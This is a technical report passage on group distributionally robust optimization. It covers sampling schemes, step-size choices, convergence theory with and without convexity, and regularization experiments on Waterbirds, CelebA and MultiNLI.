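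Some newer algorithms change how examples are sampled. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace a weakness of the original algorithm to the noise from using one of the $m$ groups at each step to represent all of them. One of their alternatives draws an example from every group at each step. The other draws a single example per step but updates the group weights with a method for bandit problems, in which a player sees only the chosen option's payoff. For convex losses, they find that both need fewer examples than the original algorithm's bound requires, by a factor of about $m$. Earlier algorithms could handle only one or $m$ examples per step, and Zhang (2025) extends this work to cases where the number available varies between steps.

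Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, use the group weights to decide what goes into each batch. If a group's weight is 0.65, about 83 of the 128 examples in a batch come from it. The gradient then needs no further scaling, and multiplying by the weight again would count it twice. They compare this with two other ways of applying the same weights:

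- **Random batches.** The code draws from the whole dataset and multiplies each example's gradient by $q_g N / n_g$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset. For a waterbird on land with $q_g = 0.25$, the multiplier is about 21, so the update depends heavily on which of these few images happen to be in the batch.
- **One group per batch.** The code picks a single group with probability $q_g$ and fills the batch from it. Larger batches reduce the noise within the group, but not the noise from the choice of group.

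When each batch draws from the groups in proportion to their weights, the only sampling noise left is within groups, and it shrinks as batches grow. On a set of handwritten digits with one rare digit, the estimated sampling variance was about 100 times lower than with one group per batch. These experiments trained models under a privacy guarantee, which requires adding noise and limiting each example's influence. The accuracy gains may therefore not carry over to ordinary training, though the variance argument doesn't depend on privacy.

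A batch filled this way may contain few or no examples from groups with low weights, which makes their losses hard to measure. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues therefore measure losses on a separate sample from every group and update the group weights only every several steps. The separate sample adds some computation, but it keeps every group's loss measurable.

### Step sizes and momentum

No single step size for the group weights suits every problem, because its effect depends on the scale of the losses and the number of updates. The sample commands for the original code use the program's default. Critical Data's *GroupDRO (Worst-Group Robustness)*, the documentation of a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, gives a default of 0.01 and uses 0.05 in an example.

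With a step size of 0.01, a constant gap of 0.5 between two groups' losses doubles the ratio of their weights in about 139 updates. With batches of 128, that is nearly four epochs on Waterbirds but about a tenth of an epoch on CelebA. After one epoch on Waterbirds, even a gap of 1.0 would make one weight only about 1.45 times the other. Such a short run would differ little from training with fixed equal weights, even if it did well on the worst group. The step size therefore needs to be chosen together with the length of training.

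Code that looks similar can also use the step size differently. In GOOD, a benchmark for models trained on graphs, the group DRO code resets the weights to equal values at every batch before applying the exponential factor. With a step size of 0.1 and the losses of the worked example, the fourth group's weight would stay at 0.284 instead of building up to 0.652. Reaching 0.652 would require a step size of 1.0. A step size copied from one program to another can therefore make group DRO weight the groups almost equally.

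Sagawa and colleagues updated the parameters with standard optimizers. They trained the image models with batches of 128 and a momentum of 0.9, so each step also includes nine-tenths of the previous one. Momentum applies only to the parameters, not to the group weights. It further delays the model's response to changes in those weights, because gradients computed under old weights continue to influence the model for about ten steps. They trained the language model with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Raising the batch size from 8 to 32 made training less noisy and slightly improved worst-group accuracy.

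They tuned the learning rate for ordinary training and used the same value for group DRO. For the image models, they kept the rate constant during training because they expected an adaptive schedule to interact differently with the two losses. These choices make the comparison cleaner, though the best rate for group DRO may be different.

### Reading the logs

The training log should include both the group weights and the group losses, since either can be misleading alone. Critical Data treats nearly equal weights as a sign of balanced performance, which is right if the group losses are also similar. If one loss stays well above the others while the weights hardly change, either the step size is too small for the number of updates or the code is resetting the weights.

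If the step size is too large, weight jumps from group to group. The model gets worse on a group that has just lost its weight, the weight returns a few updates later, and the groups' losses rise and fall in turn. Lowering the step size or using larger balanced batches should reduce these swings. A group whose weight falls very close to zero may also take a long time to regain it. For example, with a step size of 0.1, a group whose weight is a millionth of the leading group's needs about 138 updates to catch up if its loss is 1.0 higher.

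Weight that stays on one group is harder to interpret. If the group's loss is falling, the algorithm is working as intended. If the loss stays high, Critical Data offers the rule of thumb that the model relies on a shortcut linked to the group, but wrong labels or hard examples would look the same in the log. Inspecting some of the group's high-loss examples can help distinguish these causes.

Late in training, the group weights may almost stop changing because every training loss is close to zero. With a step size of 0.01, a difference of 0.001 between two groups' losses changes the ratio of their weights by only one part in 100,000 at each update. The network may only have memorized the training set, even though the steady weights can look like convergence to a fair balance. Comparing each group's training loss with its validation loss will show which has happened.

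## What the guarantees promise, and what is lost without convexity

For convex losses, a theorem limits how far the group DRO algorithm's worst-group risk can be from the lowest possible after a given number of steps. A loss is convex if its graph over the parameters never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, so every local minimum is also a global one. Linear classifiers with the usual training losses meet this condition, but neural networks don't, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

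### The bound for convex losses

Write $L(\theta, q) = \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$ for the weighted loss and $\bar\theta$ for the average of the parameters over $T$ steps. The error is the amount by which the worst-group risk of the averaged model exceeds the lowest one that any allowed parameters reach:

$$\varepsilon_T = \max_q L(\bar\theta, q) - \min_\theta \max_q L(\theta, q).$$

Sagawa and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 2, that

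$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\bigl(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\bigr)}{T}},$$

where the expectation averages over the algorithm's random draws. The constants are:

- $m$, the number of groups, and $T$, the number of steps, each of which uses one example;
- $B_\Theta$, the largest length the parameter vector may have (the allowed parameters must also form a convex set);
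- $B_\nabla$, the greatest rate at which the loss on any example can change as the parameters move, known as its Lipschitz constant;
- $B_\ell$, the largest loss on any example, with zero as the smallest possible loss.

If the three $B$ constants are all 1, the bound guarantees an expected error of at most 0.1 after about 153,000 steps for 4 groups and about 85 million for 64 groups. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. These step counts are upper limits, and real training on a convex problem may need far fewer.

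The bound applies to the data the algorithm samples from. If the algorithm samples from a fixed training set, the bound covers error measured on training losses and does not address the gap between training and test loss.

### Where the bound comes from

The proof treats training as a repeated game. At step $t$ the model plays $\theta_t$, the adversary plays $q_t$, and the model pays $L(\theta_t, q_t)$. A player's regret is how much worse it did per step than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. If the regrets are $r_\theta$ and $r_q$, then

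$$\begin{aligned}
\max_q L(\bar\theta, q) &\le \max_q \tfrac1T \textstyle\sum_t L(\theta_t, q) \\
&= \tfrac1T \textstyle\sum_t L(\theta_t, q_t) + r_q \\
&= \min_\theta \tfrac1T \textstyle\sum_t L(\theta, q_t) + r_\theta + r_q \\
&\le \min_\theta \max_q L(\theta, q) + r_\theta + r_q .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses convexity, which means that the loss at the average of several parameter settings is at most the average of their losses. The next two lines are the definitions of the two regrets. The last line holds because the average of the $q_t$ is a valid set of weights, and a model's loss under any fixed weights is at most its loss under the worst ones.

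So the error is at most the sum of the regrets, and both stay small under online mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that differ in how they measure distance. Ordinary distance gives the gradient step for $\theta$. Relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, gives the exponential rule for the group weights. Nemirovski and colleagues showed in 2009 that the regrets shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, scaled by how far each player may have to move and how large its gradients are. The logarithm in the bound comes from the group weights, because the relative entropy between an equal split and all the weight on one group is $\log m$. The regret bound for $\theta$ also depends on convexity, because it requires the loss to lie above its tangents.

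The factor $m$ comes from drawing one group at a time. The proof estimates the full list of group losses from the loss of the drawn group, multiplying that loss by $m$ and setting the other entries to zero so that the estimate is unbiased. Gradients can then be $m$ times as large, which multiplies the error by $m$ and the number of steps needed to reach a given error by $m^2$.

### Fewer examples for many groups

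The two alternative algorithms from Zhang and colleagues avoid one factor of $m$. One samples every group at each step, so it does not need to multiply by $m$. The other, a bandit version, chooses group $g$ with probability $q_g$. For the weight update, it divides by $q_g$ plus a small constant, which biases the estimate slightly but keeps it from becoming huge when $q_g$ is tiny.

Putting all constants at 1 in their theorems gives these numbers of examples for an expected error of 0.1:

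| Method | 4 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 153,000 | 85 million |
| One example from every group per step | 38,000 | 1.3 million |
| One example per step, bandit update of the weights | 38,000 | 460,000 |

There is little room for further improvement in general. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) reports a best known upper bound of order $(D^2G^2 + m\log m)/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors, where $D$ and $G$ play the roles of $B_\Theta$ and $B_\nabla$, and a lower bound of the same form. An algorithm can beat this only on problems with extra structure, such as the form of sparsity the paper studies.

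These proofs are easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a gap in a 2022 analysis by Haghtalab and colleagues. The algorithm reused the same $m$ examples for $m$ steps, but after two steps the parameters depend on those examples, so the measured losses are no longer unbiased estimates of the group risks. Haghtalab and colleagues later changed the method to use a bandit algorithm.

A bound on the expected error also allows individual runs to have much larger errors. For the version that samples every group, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that holds with any chosen probability. At 95%, its leading constant is about 15.4, compared with 2 for the bound on the expected error, so guaranteeing the same error takes about 59 times as many steps.

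When the groups are fixed training sets, an algorithm can occasionally compute exact gradients to cancel some of the sampling noise. The computation required then grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, but it also depends on the size of the groups. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) reduces this computation by a factor of $\sqrt m$ compared with the best earlier result of this kind.

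### Which premises a network breaks

The loss is not convex even for very small networks. For example, a network that multiplies its input $x$ by two parameters, $a$ and $b$, outputs $abx$. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ give identical predictions, but at their midpoint, $(0, 0)$, the output is zero for every input. If both settings give a loss of 0.01 on an example, a convex loss would be at most 0.01 at the midpoint, but the logistic loss there is 0.69. Larger networks have the same problem, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions.

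The bounds on losses and gradients are doubtful as well. The standard classification loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer, has no upper limit. Capping the parameters and inputs would restore the bounds, but probably with large constants. With $B_\Theta B_\nabla = 100$ and $B_\ell = 10$, for instance, the theorem requires about 650 million steps for 4 groups, while the 300-epoch Waterbirds run makes about 1.4 million draws.

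Practitioners also depart from the algorithm in the theorem by using minibatches, momentum and tuned step sizes. The theorem's step sizes depend on the constants and on a number of steps fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues have a version that can stop at any time, but its error has an extra logarithmic factor.

Finally, the theorem is about the average of the parameters over training, while practitioners keep the last or best parameters. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues kept each model from the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The difference between averaged and individual parameters matters even for convex losses. If two groups have losses $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, then with small steps $\theta$ keeps oscillating around the robust value of ½, and only its average approaches ½. Averaging can ruin a neural network, as the example of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$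 shows. Averaging parameters from nearby points in one training run may be harmless, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### When a fixed weighting has the same solution

Since the group weights tend to settle down in convex problems, one could ask whether training with the right fixed weights would do as well. Proposition 1 of Sagawa and colleagues answers this for convex losses. If the losses are continuous and convex, and both the allowed parameters and the uncertainty set are convex, closed and bounded, then some fixed weights $q^*$ exist for which the robust solution $\theta^*$ also minimizes the ordinary weighted loss:

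$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta\ \sum_g q^*_g R_g(\theta).$$

The proof uses the minimax theorem. Under these conditions it doesn't matter whether the model or the adversary moves first, so there is a pair $(\theta^*, q^*)$ from which neither can gain by changing alone. In particular, $\theta^*$ minimizes the loss weighted by $q^*$.

Suppose one group has the loss $\theta^2$ and the other $4(1-\theta)^2$. The larger of the two is smallest at $\theta = 2/3$, where both are 0.44. Minimizing the weighted average loss with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 gives the same solution. Equal weights give $\theta = 0.8$, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Group sizes don't affect this calculation, so weighting by inverse frequency would find the robust solution only by coincidence. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, finding the right weights means solving a robust problem anyway.

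The proposition also guarantees only that the robust solution is among the minimizers of the weighted loss. With group losses of $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, equal weights give a weighted loss of 0.5 for every $\theta$. The models at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$ therefore minimize it as well as the robust model at $\theta = ½$ does, even though each has a loss of 1 on one group.

### Three models that defeat every weighting

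Without convexity, the right weights may not exist. Suppose training can produce only three models, and let $q$ be the weight on group 1:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Weighted loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | $1-q$ | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | $q$ | 1 |

Model B is the robust choice. But $q$ and $1-q$ can't both be above 0.5, so A or C always has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, which is lower than B's. Under every weighting, the model with the lowest weighted loss therefore fails completely on one of the groups. Sagawa and colleagues use the same three pairs of losses in their counterexample, where they are points on a continuous curve.

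If B had losses of 0.4 on both groups, equal weights would select it. Weighting can find a compromise only if that compromise is better than a mixture of the extremes. Tossing a coin between A and C for each prediction would give an expected loss of 0.5 on both groups, which is lower than B's actual loss.

Some non-convex theory uses such mixtures and assumes a routine that can solve any weighted training problem almost exactly. Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and Ruszczyński (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning with Weakly Convex Losses*, describe a result of this type for CVaR, the average loss on the hardest examples, and note that implementing such a routine is NP-hard in general. Choosing between models by coin toss may also be unacceptable in practice, since every prediction comes from a model that fails on one group.

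A continuous version connects the three models. For $\theta$ between 0 and 1, let

$$\ell_1(\theta) = 1 - (1-\theta)^{1.32}, \qquad \ell_2(\theta) = 1 - \theta^{1.32}.$$

The losses are (0, 1) at $\theta = 0$, about (0.6, 0.6) at $\theta = ½$ and (1, 0) at $\theta = 1$. As $\theta$ grows, the first loss rises and the second falls, so the worst-group loss is lowest at ½. Both losses are strictly concave in $\theta$, and so is any weighted sum of them. A strictly concave function on an interval is lowest at an endpoint, so minimizing any fixed weighting again gives $\theta = 0$ or $\theta = 1$.

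### Why the algorithm leaves the robust point

In this example, group DRO does not find $\theta = ½$, at least with small steps, even though it changes its weights during training. The following calculation is original to this report, but it uses only the two formulas above and the exponential rule.

Let $x = \theta - ½$ be the distance from the robust point and $u = \log(q_1/q_2)$ the logarithm of the ratio of the group weights. At the robust point with equal weights, both are zero. There the two losses have slopes $s$ and $-s$ with $s = 1.057$, and both have a second derivative of $-c$ with $c = 0.677$. For small $x$ and $u$, the difference between the losses is about $2sx$ and the gradient of the weighted loss is about $\tfrac{s}{2}u - cx$. If each step updates the weights first, using the exact group losses, then

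$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 2\eta_q s\,x_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = (1 + \eta_\theta c)\,x_t - \tfrac12\eta_\theta s\,u_{t+1}.$$

The term with $c$ pushes $\theta$ further in whichever direction it has already moved. The term with $u$ pushes it back after a delay, because the weights take time to build up.

Together the two equations form a linear map with determinant $1 + \eta_\theta c$. Each update multiplies small areas in the plane of $x$ and $u$ by this determinant. The determinant is above 1 for any positive step size, so training can't draw all nearby starting points towards the robust point. With small steps, training pushes them away in every direction. If both step sizes are 0.1, $\theta$ oscillates around the robust point about once every 64 steps, and the oscillations double in size about every 21 steps.

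More generally, if the weighted loss has curvature $\kappa$ at the robust point, the determinant is $1 - \eta_\theta\kappa$. With small steps, training spirals inward when the weighted loss curves upward, circles when it is straight, and spirals outward when it curves downward.

In this example the swings grow until $\theta$ reaches one end of the interval and stays there. They can't settle into a steady cycle, because a cycle would enclose a fixed area, and small steps enlarge areas everywhere when both losses curve downward for every $\theta$, as they do here. At $\theta = 1$ the loss on group 1 is 1.0, but its slope is zero, so even a very large weight on group 1 doesn't move $\theta$.

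The simpler rule of training only on the group that is currently worst does work here. Below ½, group 2 is the worst and its gradient raises $\theta$. Above ½, group 1 is the worst and its gradient lowers $\theta$. The model ends up moving back and forth across the robust point, about one step at a time, and smaller steps keep it closer. Gradual weights are more stable in convex problems, but this example shows that they are not always more stable without convexity.

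Another remedy is to penalize the parameters for moving away from a slowly updated copy of themselves. If the penalty's curvature is above 0.677, the penalized loss curves upward near ½, and training returns to the robust point as long as the copy moves slowly enough. Some of the algorithms with non-convex guarantees use this kind of penalty.

The derivation leaves open whether group DRO is unstable for networks, because a network has many parameters and upward curvature in other directions can damp the swings. Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm behaved well on their networks, but the theory doesn't rule out the instability.

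### Robust solutions as stationary points

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, worked out how much of the link between robust training and fixed weights remains without convexity. Their Theorem 1 starts from a local minimum $\theta^*$ of the worst-group risk, at which the risk of every group is differentiable. Some weights $q$ then exist for which

$$\sum_g q_g \nabla R_g(\theta^*) = 0.$$

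In other words, $\theta^*$ is a stationary point of a weighted loss, meaning that the gradient of that loss is zero there. This holds because if no weighted average of the group gradients were zero, some direction would lower every group's risk. A small step in that direction would lower the worst-group risk, so $\theta^*$ couldn't be a local minimum. Theorem 2 extends this to infinitely many distributions under extra conditions, which is useful for images with small adversarial changes but not needed for a finite number of groups.

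However, a stationary point can be a minimum, a maximum or neither. In the example with the exponent 1.32, equal weights make the two slopes cancel at $\theta = ½$, as the theorem requires, but this point is the maximum of the weighted loss. Słowik and Bottou give a similar example using the costs $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a small quadratic term. The larger of the two costs is lowest at $w = 0$, where the equally weighted cost has a local maximum.

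Theorem 3 goes in the other direction. Any local minimum of a weighted loss is also a local minimum of a robust problem if we first subtract a constant from each group's loss. That constant is the loss the model already has on the group, so Model A above, with losses of 0 and 1, becomes "robust" once we subtract 1 from the loss on group 2. The theorem does not guarantee that a weighted model treats the groups acceptably, because that depends on whether the constants are acceptable.

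Słowik and Bottou also consider algorithms that alternate between lowering the weighted loss and raising the weights of groups that do badly. In the good case, the model moves to a new minimum with a lower loss on the group that gained weight, as it would with convex losses. But the weight can also keep growing while the model stays where it is, which suggests that the model can't do any better on that group. In a third case, which includes the tanh example, the model stays where it is until the weight passes some threshold, then jumps to a distant minimum where a different group does badly.

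They conclude that any robust solution such algorithms find is also a local minimum of a weighted loss. In practice, running one differs little from ordinary training with well-chosen weights. This claim is about which solutions the algorithm can reach, and someone using ordinary training would still have to find the weights.

They expect the problem to be rare in large networks. Curvature measured along training paths has been close to zero in most directions, strongly positive in a few and only weakly negative in others. More parameters may also remove the conflict between groups. If a fourth model with losses of (0, 0) joined A, B and C, it would minimize the weighted loss for any positive weights. Słowik and Bottou call this solution "a safe bet" but do not prove that it works. However, a model that fits every training example is also optimal for ordinary training, so low training losses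 no longer identify the models that do well on new data from small groups.

### Convergence without convexity

Finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is NP-hard in general, so most theorems guarantee only an approximate stationary point, usually defined as parameters where the gradient of the worst-case objective has length at most $\varepsilon$. Several such results cover robust training, but most concern objectives other than the maximum over groups.

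Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let the adversary reweight single examples and subtract a penalty for moving away from the training distribution:

$$\max_Q\ \bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \lambda\, d(Q, P)\bigr\}.$$

Here $d$ is a divergence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective can be much steeper than the loss. In one example, a loss that grows like $x^2$ leads to an objective that grows like $x^4$, and the noise in its gradients is unbounded. The method handles this by scaling each step to a fixed length and using momentum. For smooth losses with bounded gradients, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient computations to reach a gradient of length $\varepsilon$, the same order as ordinary non-convex training. The proof requires a penalty that keeps the objective smooth, but group DRO has no penalty.

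Gürbüzbalaban, Ruszczyński and Zhu (2020), in *A Stochastic Subgradient Method for Distributionally Robust Non-Convex Learning*, allow losses with kinks, such as those of networks with ReLU units. Their objective is the average loss plus $\varkappa \le 1$ times the average amount by which losses exceed that mean. They prove that their method reaches a stationary point with probability one, but give no rate. Zhu and colleagues later proved a rate of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for the same objective with a somewhat narrower class of losses. The adversary in this objective is weak because it can at most double the weight of any example. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, and this adversary could raise their share of the weight to about 2.3%, while group DRO can give them all the weight.

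Qi, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty. The worst case then has a closed form,

$$\lambda \log\Bigl(\tfrac1n \sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Bigr),$$

so the algorithm doesn't have to store a weight for each example. Their stated rate is $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, which looks much better than the others, but their $\varepsilon$ limits the squared length of the gradient. In terms of the length itself, the rate is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

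This objective is also defined over individual examples, but the proof by Qi and colleagues covers any smooth function of expected values, so it should apply to a smoothed version of group DRO that replaces the $n$ example losses with the $m$ group risks. The smoothed value is below the true worst-group risk by at most $\lambda\log m$, which is 0.014 for 4 groups and $\lambda = 0.01$. A smaller $\lambda$ gives a closer match but makes the function less smooth, which weakens the guarantee. The guarantee is also for their algorithm, not the usual one for group DRO.

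The plain maximum over groups has a kink wherever two groups tie for the highest risk. In the example with the exponent 1.32, its slope jumps from −1.06 to 1.06 at the robust point, so the gradient isn't small anywhere nearby. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) measures convergence by the gradient of the worst-case objective, which doesn't work at such a kink.

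The usual way around this is to smooth the objective, but only to measure how close a point is to being stationary. If the smoothed version (the Moreau envelope) has a small gradient at a point, a nearly stationary point of the original objective lies close by. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies a theorem of this type by Davis and Drusvyatskiy to objectives that become convex after adding a quadratic term. A stochastic subgradient method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps, and the guarantee is for parameters drawn at random from all those visited. It holds for the average of the visited parameters only when the losses are convex.

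The maximum of finitely many smooth group risks meets the condition on the objective, so the theorem can in principle cover group DRO. It would apply to the rule that trains only on the worst group, because a random example from that group gives an unbiased estimate of a valid gradient. But identifying the worst group with certainty requires a pass through the whole training set at every step.

Li, Zhu and So (2023), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, come closest to group DRO's objective, with results that cover minimizing the largest of finitely many non-convex functions. Under some regularity conditions, their algorithm reaches an approximate stationary point in $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ iterations. It keeps the parameters near a slowly moving copy of them. Because it uses exact gradients, each iteration takes far more computation than a minibatch step.

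They also list a rate of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for plain descent and ascent when the model moves much more slowly than the adversary. This is consistent with the instability derivation, because the guarantee is for additive weight updates that stop at zero, not for the exponential rule, and because a model that keeps circling very close to the robust point counts as nearly stationary.

The rates differ greatly in what they imply for precision:

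| Result | Objective | Rate | Cost of a ten times smaller $\varepsilon$ | Covers the maximum over groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | examples, divergence penalty | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 times | no |
| Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues | mean plus excess over the mean | none | unknown | no |
| Zhu and colleagues | mean plus excess over the mean | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 times | no |
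| Qi and colleagues | examples, Kullback–Leibler penalty | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | about 1,000 times | only a smoothed version |
| Li and colleagues | largest of finitely many functions | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 times | yes, with exact gradients |

Two papers treat group DRO more directly. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists the form used by Sagawa and colleagues as an application of a method that works with random samples. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) analyses group DRO for a single neuron, with a penalty on the group weights that can shrink to zero, which gives the usual objective.

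### What a stationary point leaves open

None of these rates bounds the worst-group risk itself. In the example with the exponent 1.32, the worst-group loss has zero slope at $\theta = 1$, so an algorithm that stopped there would satisfy the definition of a stationary point exactly. The worst-group loss there is 1.0, the highest value possible, compared with 0.6 at the robust point.

Qi and colleagues also give a stronger guarantee for objectives that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least proportional to the gap between the objective's value and its lowest possible value. Every stationary point is then a global minimum, and their method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value after on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples. However, the robust objective itself must satisfy the condition, and the one in the example violates it at $\theta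 = 1$.

For a particular network, the measured group losses are often more informative than any of these theorems. Losses can't be negative, so a network whose average training loss is at most 0.02 on every group is within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-group training loss, however it was trained. If one group's loss stays high, training a separate model on that group alone is a useful test. As Słowik and Bottou point out, group DRO can't do better on a group than the best model of the same type trained only for that group. If the separate model does much better, either the groups conflict or the optimization has stopped at a poor solution. If it does no better, the data or the model is the likely cause, and changing the group weights won't help.

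## Keeping the network from memorizing the small groups

A network can reach almost zero training loss on every group and still fail on new examples from one of them. Group DRO acts only on the training losses, but the risk of a group in use is

$$R_g(\theta) = \hat R_g(\theta) + \delta_g(\theta),$$

where $\delta_g$ is the group's generalization gap, the difference between its loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks have a small gap on average but a large one on the worst group. In most of their experiments, group DRO helped only once they had added much stronger regularization, meaning restrictions that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

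This problem rarely came up in earlier research on DRO. Sagawa and colleagues point out in their slides that this research mostly used small convex models or generative models, whose training and test errors on the worst group are about the same.

### When the two objectives agree

An overparameterized network has enough parameters to fit every training example, so training can bring its average loss close to zero. The loss on every group must then be close to zero too. Losses are never negative, and group $g$ makes up a share $n_g/n$ of the average, so

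$$\hat R(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g \hat R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{n}{\min_g n_g}\,\hat R(\theta).$$

On Waterbirds, the factor on the right is 4,795/56, or about 86. If the average training loss is 0.0001, the worst group's training loss is at most 0.0086. A network trained this far with ERM is therefore also nearly optimal for group DRO, and its remaining error on new data is all due to the generalization gap.

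ERM and group DRO favor different solutions when the network can't fit every training example. ERM leaves errors where they raise the average loss least. In one of the runs below, ERM classified only 20 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, but the 36 mistakes lowered its average training accuracy by just 0.75 points. Under group DRO, the same mistakes would make this group the worst-performing one, so its weight would increase.

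### The central experiment

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. Both networks started from pretrained weights. They trained each with ERM and with group DRO under up to three kinds of regularization:

- **Standard settings.** ResNet50 had its usual small $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large weights. BERT had dropout, which switches off random units during training. Training continued until the networks fitted nearly all the data.
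- **Strong penalty.** The value of $\lambda$ was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one.
- **Early stopping.** The settings were the standard ones, but training ended after one epoch for ResNet50 and three for BERT.

The table gives accuracies in percent. "Train" and "test" refer to the worst group.

| Regularization | Dataset | ERM train | ERM test | Group DRO train | Group DRO test | Average test, ERM / group DRO |
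|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 / 97.4 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 94.8 / 94.7 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.5 / 82.0 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
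| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

The CelebA results match the theory most closely. With standard settings, both methods fit the training data almost perfectly but reach 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group. With a strong penalty, neither can fit all the training data. ERM then misclassifies most of the worst group, while group DRO classifies 93.4% of it correctly in training and keeps most of that accuracy on new faces.

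Regularization alone made ERM worse on both image datasets, so comparing the two methods under the same training setting can exaggerate the benefit of group DRO. The gap on Waterbirds was 79 points with early stopping, the setting where ERM did worst. Group DRO's best result beat ERM's best by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Even these margins depend on how much effort goes into tuning ERM, which matters when comparing group DRO with simpler methods.

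The early-stopping rows also show how much worst-group accuracy group DRO can lose with longer training. On CelebA, with the same penalty and learning rate, worst-group test accuracy was 88.3% after one epoch and 41.1% after fifty. Average test accuracy rose from 91.8% to 94.7%, so someone watching only the average would have kept training.

The simple account doesn't explain the Waterbirds result, where group DRO beat ERM by 17 points under standard settings although both had fitted every training image. The test set is large enough to rule out sampling error. Two networks with zero training error can still classify new images differently, and training with different group weights may have led these two to learn different features. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, which is true of CelebA and MultiNLI but not of Waterbirds.

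On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help. Across seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10, worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. Early stopping after three epochs did work, but that was already the recommended training length for BERT, so the usual practice already provided the regularization on this dataset.

### Penalties, learning rates and epochs

The strong penalties required lower learning rates. Sagawa and colleagues used the highest rate at which training was still stable for each penalty:

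| Dataset | Standard $\lambda$ and learning rate | Strong $\lambda$ and learning rate | Epochs, standard run | Epochs, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.0001 and 0.001 | 1.0 and 0.00001 | 300 | 1 |
| CelebA | 0.0001 and 0.0001 | 0.1 and 0.00001 | 50 | 1 |
| MultiNLI | 0 and 0.00002 | no useful value found | 20 | 3 |

The link between penalty and learning rate comes from batch normalization, a part of ResNet50 that rescales the outputs of each layer to a standard size. If the weights feeding into it shrink by half, the rescaled outputs stay the same but the gradient doubles, so the same learning rate changes the direction of the weights much more. Because a strong penalty keeps shrinking the weights, training becomes unstable unless the learning rate is also lowered. The penalty also can't restrain these layers by shrinking their outputs, since batch normalization rescales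 them, so its effect is harder to predict than in a linear model.

By a rough calculation, the standard penalty barely shrinks the weights over a full training run. In PyTorch's usual optimizer, the penalty shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to $\lambda$ times the learning rate, and a momentum of 0.9 makes the total effect about ten times larger. A run of 300 epochs on Waterbirds takes about 11,000 steps. Over that run, a weight that received no gradient from the loss would lose about 1% of its size with the standard settings and about two-thirds with the strong ones. Over 50 epochs on CelebA, it would lose less than 1% with the standard settings and about half with the strong ones.

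One can start a search from these values, raising $\lambda$ by factors of ten and lowering the learning rate whenever training becomes unstable, until the network no longer fits every training example. If the model is saved after each epoch, one can also test early stopping in the same runs.

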